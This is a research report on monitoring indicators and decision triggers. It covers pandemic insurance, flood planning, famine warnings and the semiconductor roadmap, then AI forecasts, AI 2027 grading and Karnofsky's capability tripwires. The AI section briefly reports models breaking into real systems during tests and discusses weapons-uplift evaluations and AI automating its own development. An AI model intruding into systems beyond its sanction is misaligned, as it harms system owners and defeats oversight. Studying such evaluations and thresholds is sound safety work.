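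In the Center for Global Development's *A Good Idea Executed Badly*, Ritchie and Plant blamed the design of the pandemic bonds but defended the principle of parametric insurance, which pays when a measurement passes an agreed level, without waiting for a damage assessment. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, a Caribbean insurance scheme announced a payment within hours because the payment depended on the earthquake's magnitude. The pandemic bonds could not pay out until at least 14 weeks had passed. In 2014, WHO's estimate of the monthly cost of an effective Ebola response rose from $5 million to $490 million in about the same length of time.

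The conditions were slow partly because faster ones would have cost more. A rule that pays early will also pay for outbreaks that would have died out on their own, and investors charge for that risk. Sonoma County faces the same trade-off between lead time and false alarms when it sets its flood thresholds. Olga Jonas, a former World Bank economist, told Insurance Journal (*Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped*, 2020) that the triggers had to be late and complicated to make a payment less likely. Meenan agreed that the growth condition probably lowered the premiums, but doubted that investors had asked for it.

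Jonas also thought the Bank didn't need the insurance. Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary and chief economist of the World Bank, compared buying it to insuring a toaster. Ritchie and Plant's figures support them. The Facility was paying about $36 million a year to insure $430 million, and the Bank's total payments to countries had changed by more than that amount in eight of the previous nine years. In early March 2020, weeks before the bonds paid anything, the Bank announced up to $12 billion in support for countries facing Covid-19.

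The insurance paid out more than the $107.2 million that donors had spent on premiums, but one payout doesn't show that it was worth the price. *The devil's in the detail* (Tacheva, Brown and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that premiums and fees came to $39 million a year, against expected payments of about $20 million. The reinsurance companies that helped design the bonds replied that a first attempt is never perfect and that a second would be better. One lawyer who defended the idea blamed the marketing for leading people to expect money in time to contain an outbreak.

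The critics of the Facility's aim have the stronger case. A contract that waits 12 weeks and requires deaths in two countries can hardly prevent an outbreak from becoming a pandemic. Looser conditions would have released the money sooner, but the Facility would then have paid even more for protection that the Bank could provide from its own resources. The money also came without much of a plan for using it. Scott, in *The future of pandemic financing*, argued that a trigger should set off a prepared response as well as a payment. African Risk Capacity, a drought insurance scheme, makes countries write a contingency plan before they can buy a policy.

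The World Bank let the insurance lapse in July 2020 and closed the Facility the following April.

### The new "pandemic emergency"

Under the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to outbreaks, WHO's director-general can declare a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting a committee of experts. This declaration is WHO's main alarm, and it has no fixed numerical threshold. WHO declared one for Covid-19 on 30 January 2020. Many governments did little until March, when the director-general began calling Covid-19 a pandemic, although that word had no legal force under the Regulations.

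In June 2024 countries agreed to add a higher level, the "pandemic emergency". WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) reports that the changes took effect on 19 September 2025, although the United States had rejected them. To qualify, an international emergency must involve a communicable disease that has done, or is at high risk of doing, each of three things: spreading widely across several countries, exceeding the capacity of their health systems, and causing substantial social or economic disruption. It must also require rapid, coordinated international action by whole governments and societies. Unlike phase 6, this definition takes account of severity, and the director-general can declare a pandemic emergency before the harm occurs.

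Health Policy Watch's *The world has won new regulations to protect against pandemics finally passed* predicted that the new level would "trigger more effective international collaboration". But a declaration doesn't automatically trigger any particular action by governments. The director-general can recommend measures, but could already do so at the lower level, and countries don't have to adopt them. Under the amendments, governments are also asked to help one another obtain medical supplies and money, within the limits of their laws and resources. These duties apply to any international emergency, so the higher level adds urgency but no separate obligation.

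Some funds use WHO's declarations as triggers. The Pandemic Fund (2025), which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, treats an international emergency as the main trigger for its board to consider emergency financing, though the board can still say no. Declarations are simpler than the bonds' conditions but harder to predict. Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan (2025), in *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response*, cite research showing that WHO's emergency committees have applied their criteria inconsistently. They suggest that numerical triggers could guide such decisions and protect them from political pressure. But a G20 paper on lessons from Covid-19 found that both complex triggers and the need for emergency declarations had delayed funding.

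The WHO Pandemic Agreement, a separate treaty adopted in May 2025, would tie a more definite response to a pandemic emergency. Participating manufacturers would aim to give WHO access to 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as they made them, and to donate at least half of that share. These terms would bind companies that signed contracts with WHO, rather than governments. Countries adopted the agreement before settling the annex needed to put the system into operation.

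## Which programmes kept watching and acted?

A few programmes have monitored their indicators for a decade or more and changed their plans in response. The best example is the plan that protects London from high tides. Dutch water managers, the semiconductor industry and the Japanese government also went back to their lists, with more mixed results. Two humanitarian emergencies, a famine in Somalia and a flood in Bangladesh, help explain why good monitoring leads to action only in some places.

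### The Thames Estuary

Walls, embankments and gates protect 1.42 million people along the tidal Thames. The best known is the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates in east London that the Environment Agency closes when it expects a dangerously high tide. In 2012 the agency and its partners published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for managing tidal floods to the end of the century. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the planners set out several sequences of works and a procedure for switching between them.

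The agency monitors ten indicators, which it divides into 27 more detailed measures. They include sea level, river flows, the condition of the defences, Barrier closures, and the number of people and homes at risk. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2016), a summary of the first review, explains that the plan requires the agency to check the indicators after five years, carry out a full review after ten, and then repeat the cycle. The agency has kept to this fairly well. It published its ten-year monitoring results in 2021 and the updated plan in April 2023, a year later than it had promised. At the recent rate, the sea rises less than 4 millimetres in a year. The 15-year review was planned for 2025, and a summary of it has been on the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023) page since August 2026.

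The planners fixed the heights of future defences and left only the dates open. The date for raising the walls upstream of the Barrier depends on how often the Barrier has to close. Each closure adds to maintenance costs, disrupts shipping and leaves less time for repairs, so the agency set a limit of 50 closures a year on average. As the sea rises, more high tides will threaten to overtop the walls in central London, and operators will close the Barrier more often unless the walls are raised. The agency therefore estimates when closures will reach the limit and works back from that date. It is applying its trigger to a projection decades ahead, much as Sonoma County acts on a predicted crest.

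Using an average also prevents false alarms. Operators closed the Barrier 50 times in the year from mid-2013, according to the Environment Agency's ten-year monitoring review, *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021). But in most years since it opened they closed it five times or fewer, and the agency found no statistically significant increase in closures. A rule based on a single year would have triggered expensive building work because of one bad winter.

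Sea level gave a clearer signal. At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, it rose by about 1.4 millimetres a year between 1911 and 2018, but by 3.6 millimetres a year after 1990. River flows had mostly increased over 30 years, but the agency couldn't tell whether the increase was more than natural variation. It cancelled a survey of public attitudes, another indicator, because of Covid-19.

The full review changed several dates, which the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists:

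| Decision or work | 2012 plan | 2023 plan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raise defences upstream of the Barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
| Raise defences downstream of the Barrier | By 2040 | By 2040, with 10 to 15 years for planning instead of 5 |
| Have the new or upgraded Barrier working | By 2070 | By 2070 |

The upstream deadline moved 15 years earlier, although the Barrier wasn't closing more often. The 2021 review gave two reasons to expect an earlier date. The agency had adopted a higher projection of sea level rise, 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, and had raised its estimate of the typical spring tide. Better forecasts and baselines therefore mattered at least as much as any new gauge reading. A programme that only compared readings with old thresholds would have missed both changes.

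One indicator, the share of defences in the required condition, did cross a threshold. It fell from 98.6 percent at the five-year review to 97.5 percent, below the target of 98 percent. The agency promised to prioritise repairs to the substandard defences. But it maintains only 12 percent of the defences, or 39 percent by length, and has to persuade or compel other owners to maintain the rest.

The plan has been funded so far. The Institution of Civil Engineers' *Thames Estuary Asset Management 2100 Programme (TEAM2100)* puts the cost of the works programme that began in 2015 at £450 million. The later stages are less secure. The plan's advisory group asked the environment secretary for a long-term funding solution and for legal force in local planning, as UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group* reports. The review has changed official deadlines, which is more than most foresight programmes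 achieve, but no one will know until 2050 whether the walls went up on time.

### The Dutch signal group

The Dutch Delta Programme is the national plan for flood protection, fresh water and adapting towns to the climate. Ministers and local authorities revise its main strategies every six years. A government official, the Delta Commissioner, coordinates the work and submits a new edition of the programme each year. In *Koers houden in de delta* (2016), the Dutch environmental assessment agency (PBL) recommended setting up a group to look out for changes that might require an earlier revision. The commissioner set up the group that year.

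This Signal Group consists of experts from bodies such as the national weather service, the statistics office and the water research institute Deltares. Each January they scan for new developments, and by the autumn they give the commissioner a public report. The commissioner presents it to the programme's steering group and can choose to use it in the advice that accompanies the next edition of the Delta Programme. The minister for water has to respond to that advice.

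The process can also take a long time. The group delivered its 2021 report in December, and the commissioner was to respond the following spring, according to the Delta Programme (2021). The commissioner then cited the report in the programme for 2023. This pace is acceptable for a rising sea, and the programme's motto allows for changes "every year if necessary, every six years if possible".

The group's most important signal was that sea level might rise much faster after 2050. According to an external evaluation, *Resultaten externe evaluatie Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma en aanbevelingen voor vervolg* (Petersen and van Popering-Verkerk, 2022), the ministry strongly doubted that such a weak signal justified studying whether to change existing decisions. Even so, it agreed with the commissioner to start a research programme on sea level rise, whose results would feed into the six-yearly review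 due in 2026. Some people interviewed for the evaluation credited the group with this, while others said that the research was already on its way and that the group was one of many influences.

The ministry's doubts illustrate "convincibility", an easily overlooked criterion for signposts in *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals to adapt to uncertain climate change*. A measurement can be accurate and early but still fail to persuade the people who would have to pay for a response. Research was a sensible compromise because it was cheap compared with new dikes and would make the next decision easier.

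The group was much less successful with its list of indicators. The Delta Programme named eight in 2018, but the group never monitored them systematically, and its online dashboard showed different ones. One person involved thought a fixed list was too rigid to keep up with events. The evaluators advised the group to stop collecting its own data and concentrate on interpreting the many databases Dutch institutes already had. That is reasonable for sea level, which other people will measure anyway, but riskier for social and political changes, which the group had been slow to cover and others may not be measuring for this purpose.

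The group also had few resources. Members described the work as a labour of love, and their institutes could claim at most €10,000 per member for extra work. The chair did much of the writing. In a survey of people involved in the Delta Programme, two thirds of respondents did not know the group, although only about 4 percent of those invited replied. Six of the 15 people interviewed seriously doubted that the group added much. An official at the ministry complained that its signals were sometimes hard to fit into policy or came without money to act on them.

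When the chair left for a post at the UN's climate panel, the group skipped its 2023 report. In March 2024 the Deltacommissaris (2024) confirmed the group's mandate, dropped the dashboard and appointed a small core group, whose outside members would be paid and serve four-year terms. Arthur Petersen, who had co-written the evaluation, became chair. The next report, Signaalgroep Deltaprogramma's *Advies Signaalgroep 2024* (2024), contained five signals. The group survived losing the person it most depended on, largely because it had a secretary on the commissioner's staff and a client who still wanted its advice.

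### The semiconductor roadmap

For more than two decades, computer chip makers jointly published what they would need to invent and by when. American firms had preferred to work independently, but in the 1980s they were losing ground to Japanese competitors. In an account from the National Academies, Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, recalled that American suppliers of chipmaking equipment had nearly fallen behind the Japanese as well. Industry leaders began looking for ways to work together.

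The US trade association produced national roadmaps in 1992, 1994 and 1997. Associations from Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan then joined, and the first international edition appeared in 1999. Members fully revised it in odd-numbered years and updated its tables in even-numbered ones. Sixteen groups of experts from chipmakers, suppliers, universities and government laboratories produced the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009), which looked 15 years ahead. In one table, a measure of the spacing between features on flash memory chips was to shrink from 38 nanometres in 2009 to 15.9 in 2016 and 6.3 in 2024.

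The experts coloured each target according to how confident they were of meeting it. White meant manufacturers already had a solution and were improving it. Yellow meant they knew of a solution but still had to develop it, and another mark showed that a temporary workaround would do. Red meant nobody knew how to manufacture what the target required. Engineers called a run of red cells the "Red Brick Wall". The 2009 edition stresses that red numbers were warnings rather than targets, because some readers had assumed that any number in the tables was certain to be met.

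A red cell is an unusually useful signpost because it has a date, a physical quantity and an obvious response, which is to research that problem. The groups could also check every year whether it had turned yellow. An ITRS edition from the early 2000s placed most of the red areas within five years, yet the industry kept shrinking its chips for well over a decade.

Firms contributed staff and sponsorship because the research had become too expensive for any of them to do alone. The shared timetable also let equipment makers see what their customers would want, and let each chipmaker see roughly what its rivals were aiming for. No company had to meet the targets, but companies measured themselves against one another, and the ITRS accepted that the roadmap was to some extent a self-fulfilling prophecy. Its forecasts therefore look more accurate than they would have if they hadn't influenced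 the firms. This was no drawback for the firms, which wanted progress more than accurate predictions, but a list of dangers that made those dangers more likely would be much less welcome.

The members also changed indicators that had stopped working. For years they had summarised the industry's progress in a single number, the "technology node", based on the finest spacing of metal lines on any chip, usually a memory chip. By 2009 different kinds of chip were improving in different ways, and companies were using the term loosely in press releases, so the editors dropped it.

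The roadmap is harder to connect to particular decisions. Its editors believed it had improved research spending throughout the industry, but they were not neutral. A plausible example is the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative, which the industry set up to look for a successor to the conventional transistor. *Scaling Moore's Wall*, a dissertation on how the industry responded to the approaching limit, concludes that existing institutions might not be able to cope with it despite this initiative. Companies could see the limit years in advance and spend money on it without finding a solution.

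By 2016 the roadmap was ending. MIT Technology Review reported that the industry was scrapping it as Intel delayed its next generation of chips and lengthened the gap between later ones. In February, the *Nature* article *The chips are down for Moore's law* (2016) reported that the industry would soon stop pursuing Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Only a handful of companies could still afford the most advanced factories, so they had less need of a common timetable, and firms making phones, sensors and data centres wanted different things from their chips. The engineering society IEEE started a successor with a broader scope. The monitoring had lasted as long as its sponsors shared a goal, and a private programme could hardly be expected to continue after that.

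### Japan's expert surveys

The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1970–71. It uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of everyone's answers and can then revise their own. In the first survey, participants estimated when each of more than 600 possible developments would happen. NISTEP, a government research institute founded in 1988, later took over the surveys.

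Later rounds systematically checked the old forecasts, which few foresight programmes attempt. About 20 years after the first survey, experts judged that roughly two thirds of the developments it covered had happened at least partly, but fewer than a third had happened fully. The success rate therefore depends on whether partial success counts. These experts came from the same fields as the forecasters and may have been inclined to see progress. Even so, publishing the results gave users of the next survey some idea of how far to trust it.

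This checked the forecasters' accuracy but was not a warning system, because no ministry had promised to act if a development came early or late. The surveys have informed Japan's five-year science plans, but it is difficult to identify a spending decision that changed because an old forecast had proved right or wrong. The surveys have lasted because a permanent institute runs them and the government needs material for each new plan.

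### Famine in Somalia

Before the 2011 famine in Somalia, the American-funded Famine Early Warning Systems Network and a unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization tracked rainfall, harvests, food prices and malnutrition there. From August 2010, when forecasters expected poor rains, the two organisations issued dozens of bulletins and briefings. By March 2011 they were warning that famine was possible if the next rains failed as well. Those rains failed, and the UN declared a famine in two regions on 20 July.

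Most of the large-scale aid arrived after that declaration. In a 2013 study, the epidemiologists Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson estimated that about 258,000 more people died between October 2010 and April 2012 than would have died otherwise, around half of them children under five.

The official definition of famine contributed to the delay. It requires, among other things, that at least 30 percent of young children be acutely malnourished and at least two people in 10,000 die every day. These thresholds are clear and hard to exaggerate, which protects the word from misuse, but donors who wait for them act only after many people have already died. The earlier bulletins gave far more lead time, but no donor had agreed in advance to release money in response to them.

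An automatic payment would not have removed two other obstacles to aid. The armed group al-Shabaab controlled much of the famine area and had forced out many aid agencies, and American counter-terrorism laws made agencies afraid of prosecution if supplies reached the group. These obstacles explain part of the delay, but they still existed in August 2011, when far more money was arriving.

Somalia faced another severe drought in 2016 and 2017. The same organisations warned of famine, donors gave much more in the first months of 2017, and the UN did not have to declare one. The extra money may not be the only reason, because al-Shabaab held less territory by then and agencies had learned to send cash by mobile phone. Still, the comparison with the earlier drought suggests that similar warnings can produce very different responses.

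### Paying before the flood

Forecast-based financing is meant to make the response depend less on a fresh decision. An aid agency and its donors agree beforehand on a forecast threshold, a plan and a sum of money, and the money is available once the forecast passes the threshold. The World Bank's pandemic insurance also paid by formula, but only after people had died.

The United Nations tried this on the Jamuna river in Bangladesh in 2020, using two thresholds. Agencies would get ready if a global model gave more than a 50 percent chance of a flow high enough to occur only about once in five years. They would act if the national flood centre's five-day forecast then put the river well above its official danger level. The model's forecast passed the first threshold on 4 July, and the national forecast passed the second a week later. The UN's emergency fund provided about $5.2 million, and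 the World Food Programme sent roughly $53 to each of more than 23,000 households.

Ashley Pople and colleagues (2021) evaluated these payments in *Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response*. They surveyed households about three months after the flood and compared recipients with similar households that had not been paid. Recipients were 36 percent less likely to have gone a day without eating during the flood. They also ate better at the time of the survey, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed less on expensive terms.

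The programme did not choose recipients at random, so the two groups may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The study also mainly compared cash with no cash. It is good evidence that the payments helped, but much weaker evidence that paying people before a flood helps more than paying them the same amount a few weeks later.

The flood came, so this case provides no direct evidence about the effects of false alarms, but a 50 percent threshold will certainly produce some. Acting in two steps limits the harm, because a false alarm at the first step wastes only some preparation. A false alarm at the second step gives $53 to a poor family that turns out not to need it for a flood, which is far less harmful than evacuating a city unnecessarily. If an agency chooses a response that does some good whether or not the disaster happens, it can set a lower threshold and gain lead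 time.

### Slow hazards or good institutions?

| Case | Signs watched | Who watched, and how often | Who paid | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thames | Ten, including sea level and closures | Environment Agency, every 5 years | Mainly government | Upstream deadline brought forward 15 years |
| Delta Programme | Climate and social trends; eight indicators not kept up | Signal Group, nearly every year | Government and members' institutes | New research on sea level, partly due to the group |
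| Chip roadmap | Technical targets, graded by colour | Industry groups, every year | Companies and their associations | Research priorities, though individual decisions are hard to trace |
| Japan's surveys | Hundreds of forecast developments | A government institute, about every 5 years | Government | Material for science plans; no clear single decision |
| Somalia, 2010–11 | Rain, prices, malnutrition | Two monitoring bodies, continuously | Foreign donors | Large-scale aid, mostly after famine began |
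| Bangladesh, 2020 | River forecasts | Flood forecasters, daily in the season | UN emergency fund | Cash sent on a forecast |

Easy measurement helps people get an accurate reading, but it doesn't make them act on it, so it can't fully explain the success of the Thames plan. Sea level rises slowly, anyone can check a tide gauge, and no enemy is trying to hide the water. Somalia's drought was also fairly slow, developing over almost a year, and specialists measured it well, but timely action didn't follow. The British government's tasks after Exercise Cygnus were even easier to check, and most of them were unfinished three years later.

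Good institutions aren't sufficient either. They also need signs that experts know how to interpret and a response that works. The American Watch Committee had a permanent staff, a weekly schedule and access to the White House, and it still expected no war in October 1973. The chip companies' roadmap was better organised than almost anything else in this record, but the companies' research could not overcome every physical limit.

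A slow hazard is easier to manage mainly because it leaves room for delay. A programme can act in time if the interval between reviews, plus the time needed to respond, is shorter than the lead time. On the Thames, a review every five years is frequent enough for walls due in 2050. That would be far too infrequent on the Jamuna, where daily forecasts and money agreed in advance made a few days' lead time sufficient. Programmes can therefore succeed against fast hazards too, although a committee has much less time to debate each reading.

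The programmes that lasted had users who regularly needed their results. The Environment Agency had a plan to revise, the Delta Commissioner had an annual programme to submit, Japanese ministries had a science plan to write, and chipmakers needed the next edition to plan their own research. Many of the technology programmes that lapsed produced signals for anyone who might be interested. Contributors also need a reason to keep supplying information, which is why *Designing monitoring arrangements for collaborative learning about adaptation pathways* includes reciprocity in its approach. Chip companies got their competitors' best estimates in return for their own. The Dutch experts got rather little in return, and their programme nearly depended on one person's willingness to write.

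Monitoring continues when someone regularly uses the results, but the larger difference between the two humanitarian cases was whether anyone had agreed on a response beforehand. In Somalia, many people read the monitors' reports, but they then had to find money and argue about whether the evidence was strong enough. In Bangladesh, the donors had gone through most of that argument before the river rose.

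Six cases can't fully separate these explanations, especially since most were included because they went well. The type of hazard also affects the institution. Slow, measurable hazards probably get better institutions partly because they have usually done harm before. The North Sea flood of 1953 killed about 300 people in England and more than 1,800 in the Netherlands, and both countries built their modern defences in response. People who had seen the damage were willing to pay for gauges, barriers and permanent staff.

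## Is anyone tracking the indicators from AI forecasts?

Several groups are tracking these indicators, and AI forecasters check their old predictions more often than most of the programmes described so far. But the checks usually lead to a new forecast rather than a decision by a company or government. The most systematic attempt to work out which signs would come first seems to have had no follow-up.

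### Canaries for advanced AI

In *Canaries in Technology Mines* (2020), Cremer and Whittlestone pointed out that surveys asked experts when very advanced AI would arrive but not what would happen first, and that projects measuring current AI progress didn't work out which measurements mattered most. They proposed looking for "canaries", early warning signs named after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air.

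In their method, researchers first ask experts from many fields what current AI can't do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. The experts then draw arrows between the milestones, where an arrow from A to B means that progress on A makes progress on B more likely. The milestones with the most outgoing arrows are the canaries, because reaching one of them should make progress on many others more likely.

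Cremer and Whittlestone tried this method on "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that matches an average adult on the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. They interviewed 25 experts, 14 in machine learning or computer science and the rest in fields such as psychology, neuroscience and philosophy. The interviews produced 34 milestones, from grammar to conscious perception. Cremer and Whittlestone then drew the map themselves, without the expert panel that the method calls for, so they described the results as preliminary.

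The map produced two canaries, or early warning signs. One was symbol-like representation, the ability to break information into abstract parts that a system can recombine. This was expected to help with grammar, mathematics and forming concepts. The other was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and revise it later, which had arrows to five more milestones, including continual learning. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021), a later version, added the ability to reason about things that can't be seen, such as intentions.

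They also suggested ways to track the canaries, for example with a database of relevant papers, new tests, public forecasts and repeated consultations with experts. They preferred a low bar for calling something a canary, since watching a few irrelevant milestones would do less harm than missing an important one. They also saw a risk that AI developers might use a good map to decide what to work on next.

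A search of research papers posted since June 2021 and a general web search found no record of anyone tracking the list. Nobody was responsible for tracking it, because the authors left testing the method to future work. The canaries would also have been hard to monitor. Some of the abilities that were supposed to follow them have clearly arrived, and AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. But it is unclear whether symbol-like representation, one of the canaries, came first, because the list has no test for it.

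This problem extends beyond one list. The post *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* says its author knew of no organised set of milestones that were clearly defined, easy to evaluate and plausibly on the path to transformative AI. Newer measurement schemes may help. Models soon reach the top of most tests, but *Tracking AI Progress Across 18 Cognitive Dimensions* describes a scheme with scales that are meant to stay useful as models improve.

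### Forecasts that people went back to

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 participants answered 172 questions about threats such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. The participants were experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting events. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers compared the forecasts with those answers.

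Both groups badly underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they had assigned to the outcomes that occurred, taken from *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
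| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they weren't simply pessimistic about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that extended the current trend, partly because many of the questions were about things that change slowly.

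The organisers had hoped that accuracy on the early questions would show whose views about long-term risk to trust, but the correlations between accuracy and beliefs about the risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The early questions were therefore poor signposts, since the answers didn't help to decide between people who expected a catastrophe and people who did not. The next group of questions is due in 2030. A gap of about five years suits the Thames, but AI can change a great deal in that time.

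The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has revisited its predictions much sooner. In April 2025 it published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario included many dated predictions so that people could check them. The group writes a detailed scenario, waits, estimates how fast events are moving along it, and adjusts its forecast.

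The AI Futures Project published the first results in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. The group had expected the best score on a software engineering test to reach 85 percent by mid-2025, and it reached 74.5 percent. But OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

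The group reached the 65 percent figure by averaging the results by category. Counting each of the 15 predictions equally would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent, because seven of them were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. The group preferred the lower figure because it thought computing power was a less direct guide to what AI can do. It also disclosed that one of its original graphs contained an error. Progress in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete was at 66 percent of the pace in the published graph but 104 percent of the pace in a corrected one.

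The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that the estimate had risen to between 70 and 90 percent by the middle of 2026. The group had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the mid-2025 test scores, so the rise doesn't necessarily mean that events had caught up with the scenario. The group also admitted that the scenario's section on mid-2026 was "more of a miss", mainly because, as far as it knew, China's government had not merged the country's AI projects.

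The group is grading its own work, and an outside grader might be less generous about the predictions that have no numbers. But it published its misses and then changed its forecasts. Over the course of 2025 it moved its expected date for advanced AI later, and by mid-2026 it had moved the date slightly earlier again. Among the foresight programmes in this record, only the chip industry's roadmap was revised as often.

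Other forecasters keep similar records. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its predictions since 2018 and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a public survey of forecasts for that year. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster scores ten predictions five months early because one of them already seemed outdated.

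CSET-Foretell was closer to government. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, launched the platform in 2020 to collect forecasts from the public on technology and security. The centre broke broad scenarios into narrower questions with measurable answers, much like choosing signposts. The University of Maryland later took over the platform and renamed it INFER, and it then moved to the research organisation RAND. Unlike Signtific, it continued after its first sponsor's involvement ended. Such a platform makes it easy to list indicators and keep measuring them, but it is not established whether any official changed a decision because of its forecasts.

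### Karnofsky's six tripwires

Some people who draw up AI indicators deliberately don't tie them to decisions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists several indicators, including how far AI has automated AI research, and says their value lies in shared vocabulary and regular assessment, "not in pre-committing to specific responses". In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), Holden Karnofsky instead looked for capabilities that would justify expensive safeguards agreed in advance. Karnofsky was then a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, and disclosed that he was married to the president of Anthropic.

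Karnofsky wanted each tripwire to involve a plausible threat that would be hard to guard against and might arrive fairly soon. The potential damage had to be very high, such as a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion. He also proposed a "limit eval" for each one, the hardest test that anyone could practically run. Words such as "dramatically" and "moderately resourced" appear throughout the list. He gave example figures for some of them but expected each company or government to adjust the figures to its own risk tolerance, so an outsider can't always tell whether a model has crossed a tripwire.

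The first tripwire is a model that can guide someone with a college education but no special expertise through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky's limit eval would give novices safe laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, some with the model's help and some without. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial much like this with 153 novices. AI help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks.

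The trial is much better evidence than a written quiz, but it tested models from mid-2025. By September 2026, Anthropic was treating a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, as able to give serious help with known weapons. Trials like this are the best test, but they are slow, so companies may have replaced the models by the time the results appear.

The second tripwire is a model that could raise several modest state weapons programmes to the level that a well-funded team of top experts had in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged in November 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a related but different threshold, for new kinds of weapon. Outsiders are unlikely to be able to test for the tripwire directly, because they would need to run a trial inside a secret weapons programme.

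Two more tripwires concern hacking. One is a model that would make a middling state's remote operations as good as those of the best intelligence services. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests. The intrusions were serious, but they don't show that a state could use the models to run, for example, a coordinated attack on power stations.

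The other tripwire is a dramatic increase in the rate at which people find serious vulnerabilities. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, from December 2026, said the two companies had restricted access to weaknesses they had found. Those weaknesses are the kind of discovery the tripwire is meant to catch, but judging whether the rate has risen requires comparing counts from two periods.

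For persuasion, Karnofsky suggested that researchers estimate how much it costs to change one vote using AI and compare this with television advertising or canvassing. This measure is fairly clear, but it still needs a threshold for how much cheaper AI would have to be.

The last tripwire, on AI research, has two alternative conditions. The first is that AI can do all the work of a leading company's main research teams at a similar cost. That had not happened by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one, and they achieved 15 percent and 2 percent of its gain. Estimates of how much AI helps programmers were also well short of full automation. In the mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, one forecaster's median estimate was a doubling of speed, while Anthropic's staff had put the figure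 at about four times. A participant in the interview study *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had suggested watching for a tenfold increase in researchers' output.

The evidence is stronger for the second condition, that AI leads to a dramatic acceleration in progress compared with 2022 to 2024. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated that OpenAI's models' errors in predicting unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. That is a dramatic acceleration by most standards, at least on one measure at one company.

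But Karnofsky's wording requires that AI caused it, and companies were also spending far more on computing power. Accounts differ even within Google DeepMind. In October 2026 the company reported no significant speed-up from AI, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building new models was a major factor in recent gains.

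| Tripwire | Position in late 2026 | What makes it hard to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guide a novice to a catastrophic weapon | Open for the newest models | Trials lag behind the models |
| Raise modest state weapons programmes to expert level | Not established | Secrecy |
| Raise a middling state's hacking to the top level | Not established | Single break-ins don't measure a whole campaign |
| Dramatically speed up the discovery of vulnerabilities | Plausibly met | No agreed rate or baseline |
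| Make persuasion dramatically cheaper | Not established | No agreed size of effect |
| Automate AI research, or dramatically speed it up | Automation not met; acceleration plausibly met | Disagreement about the cause |

Karnofsky expected other people to refine the list and left enforcement and accountability for separate work. His sketch covers only the first of the five stages. AI companies have written similar thresholds into their policies and assigned staff to test for them.

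### Promises nobody made in 2020

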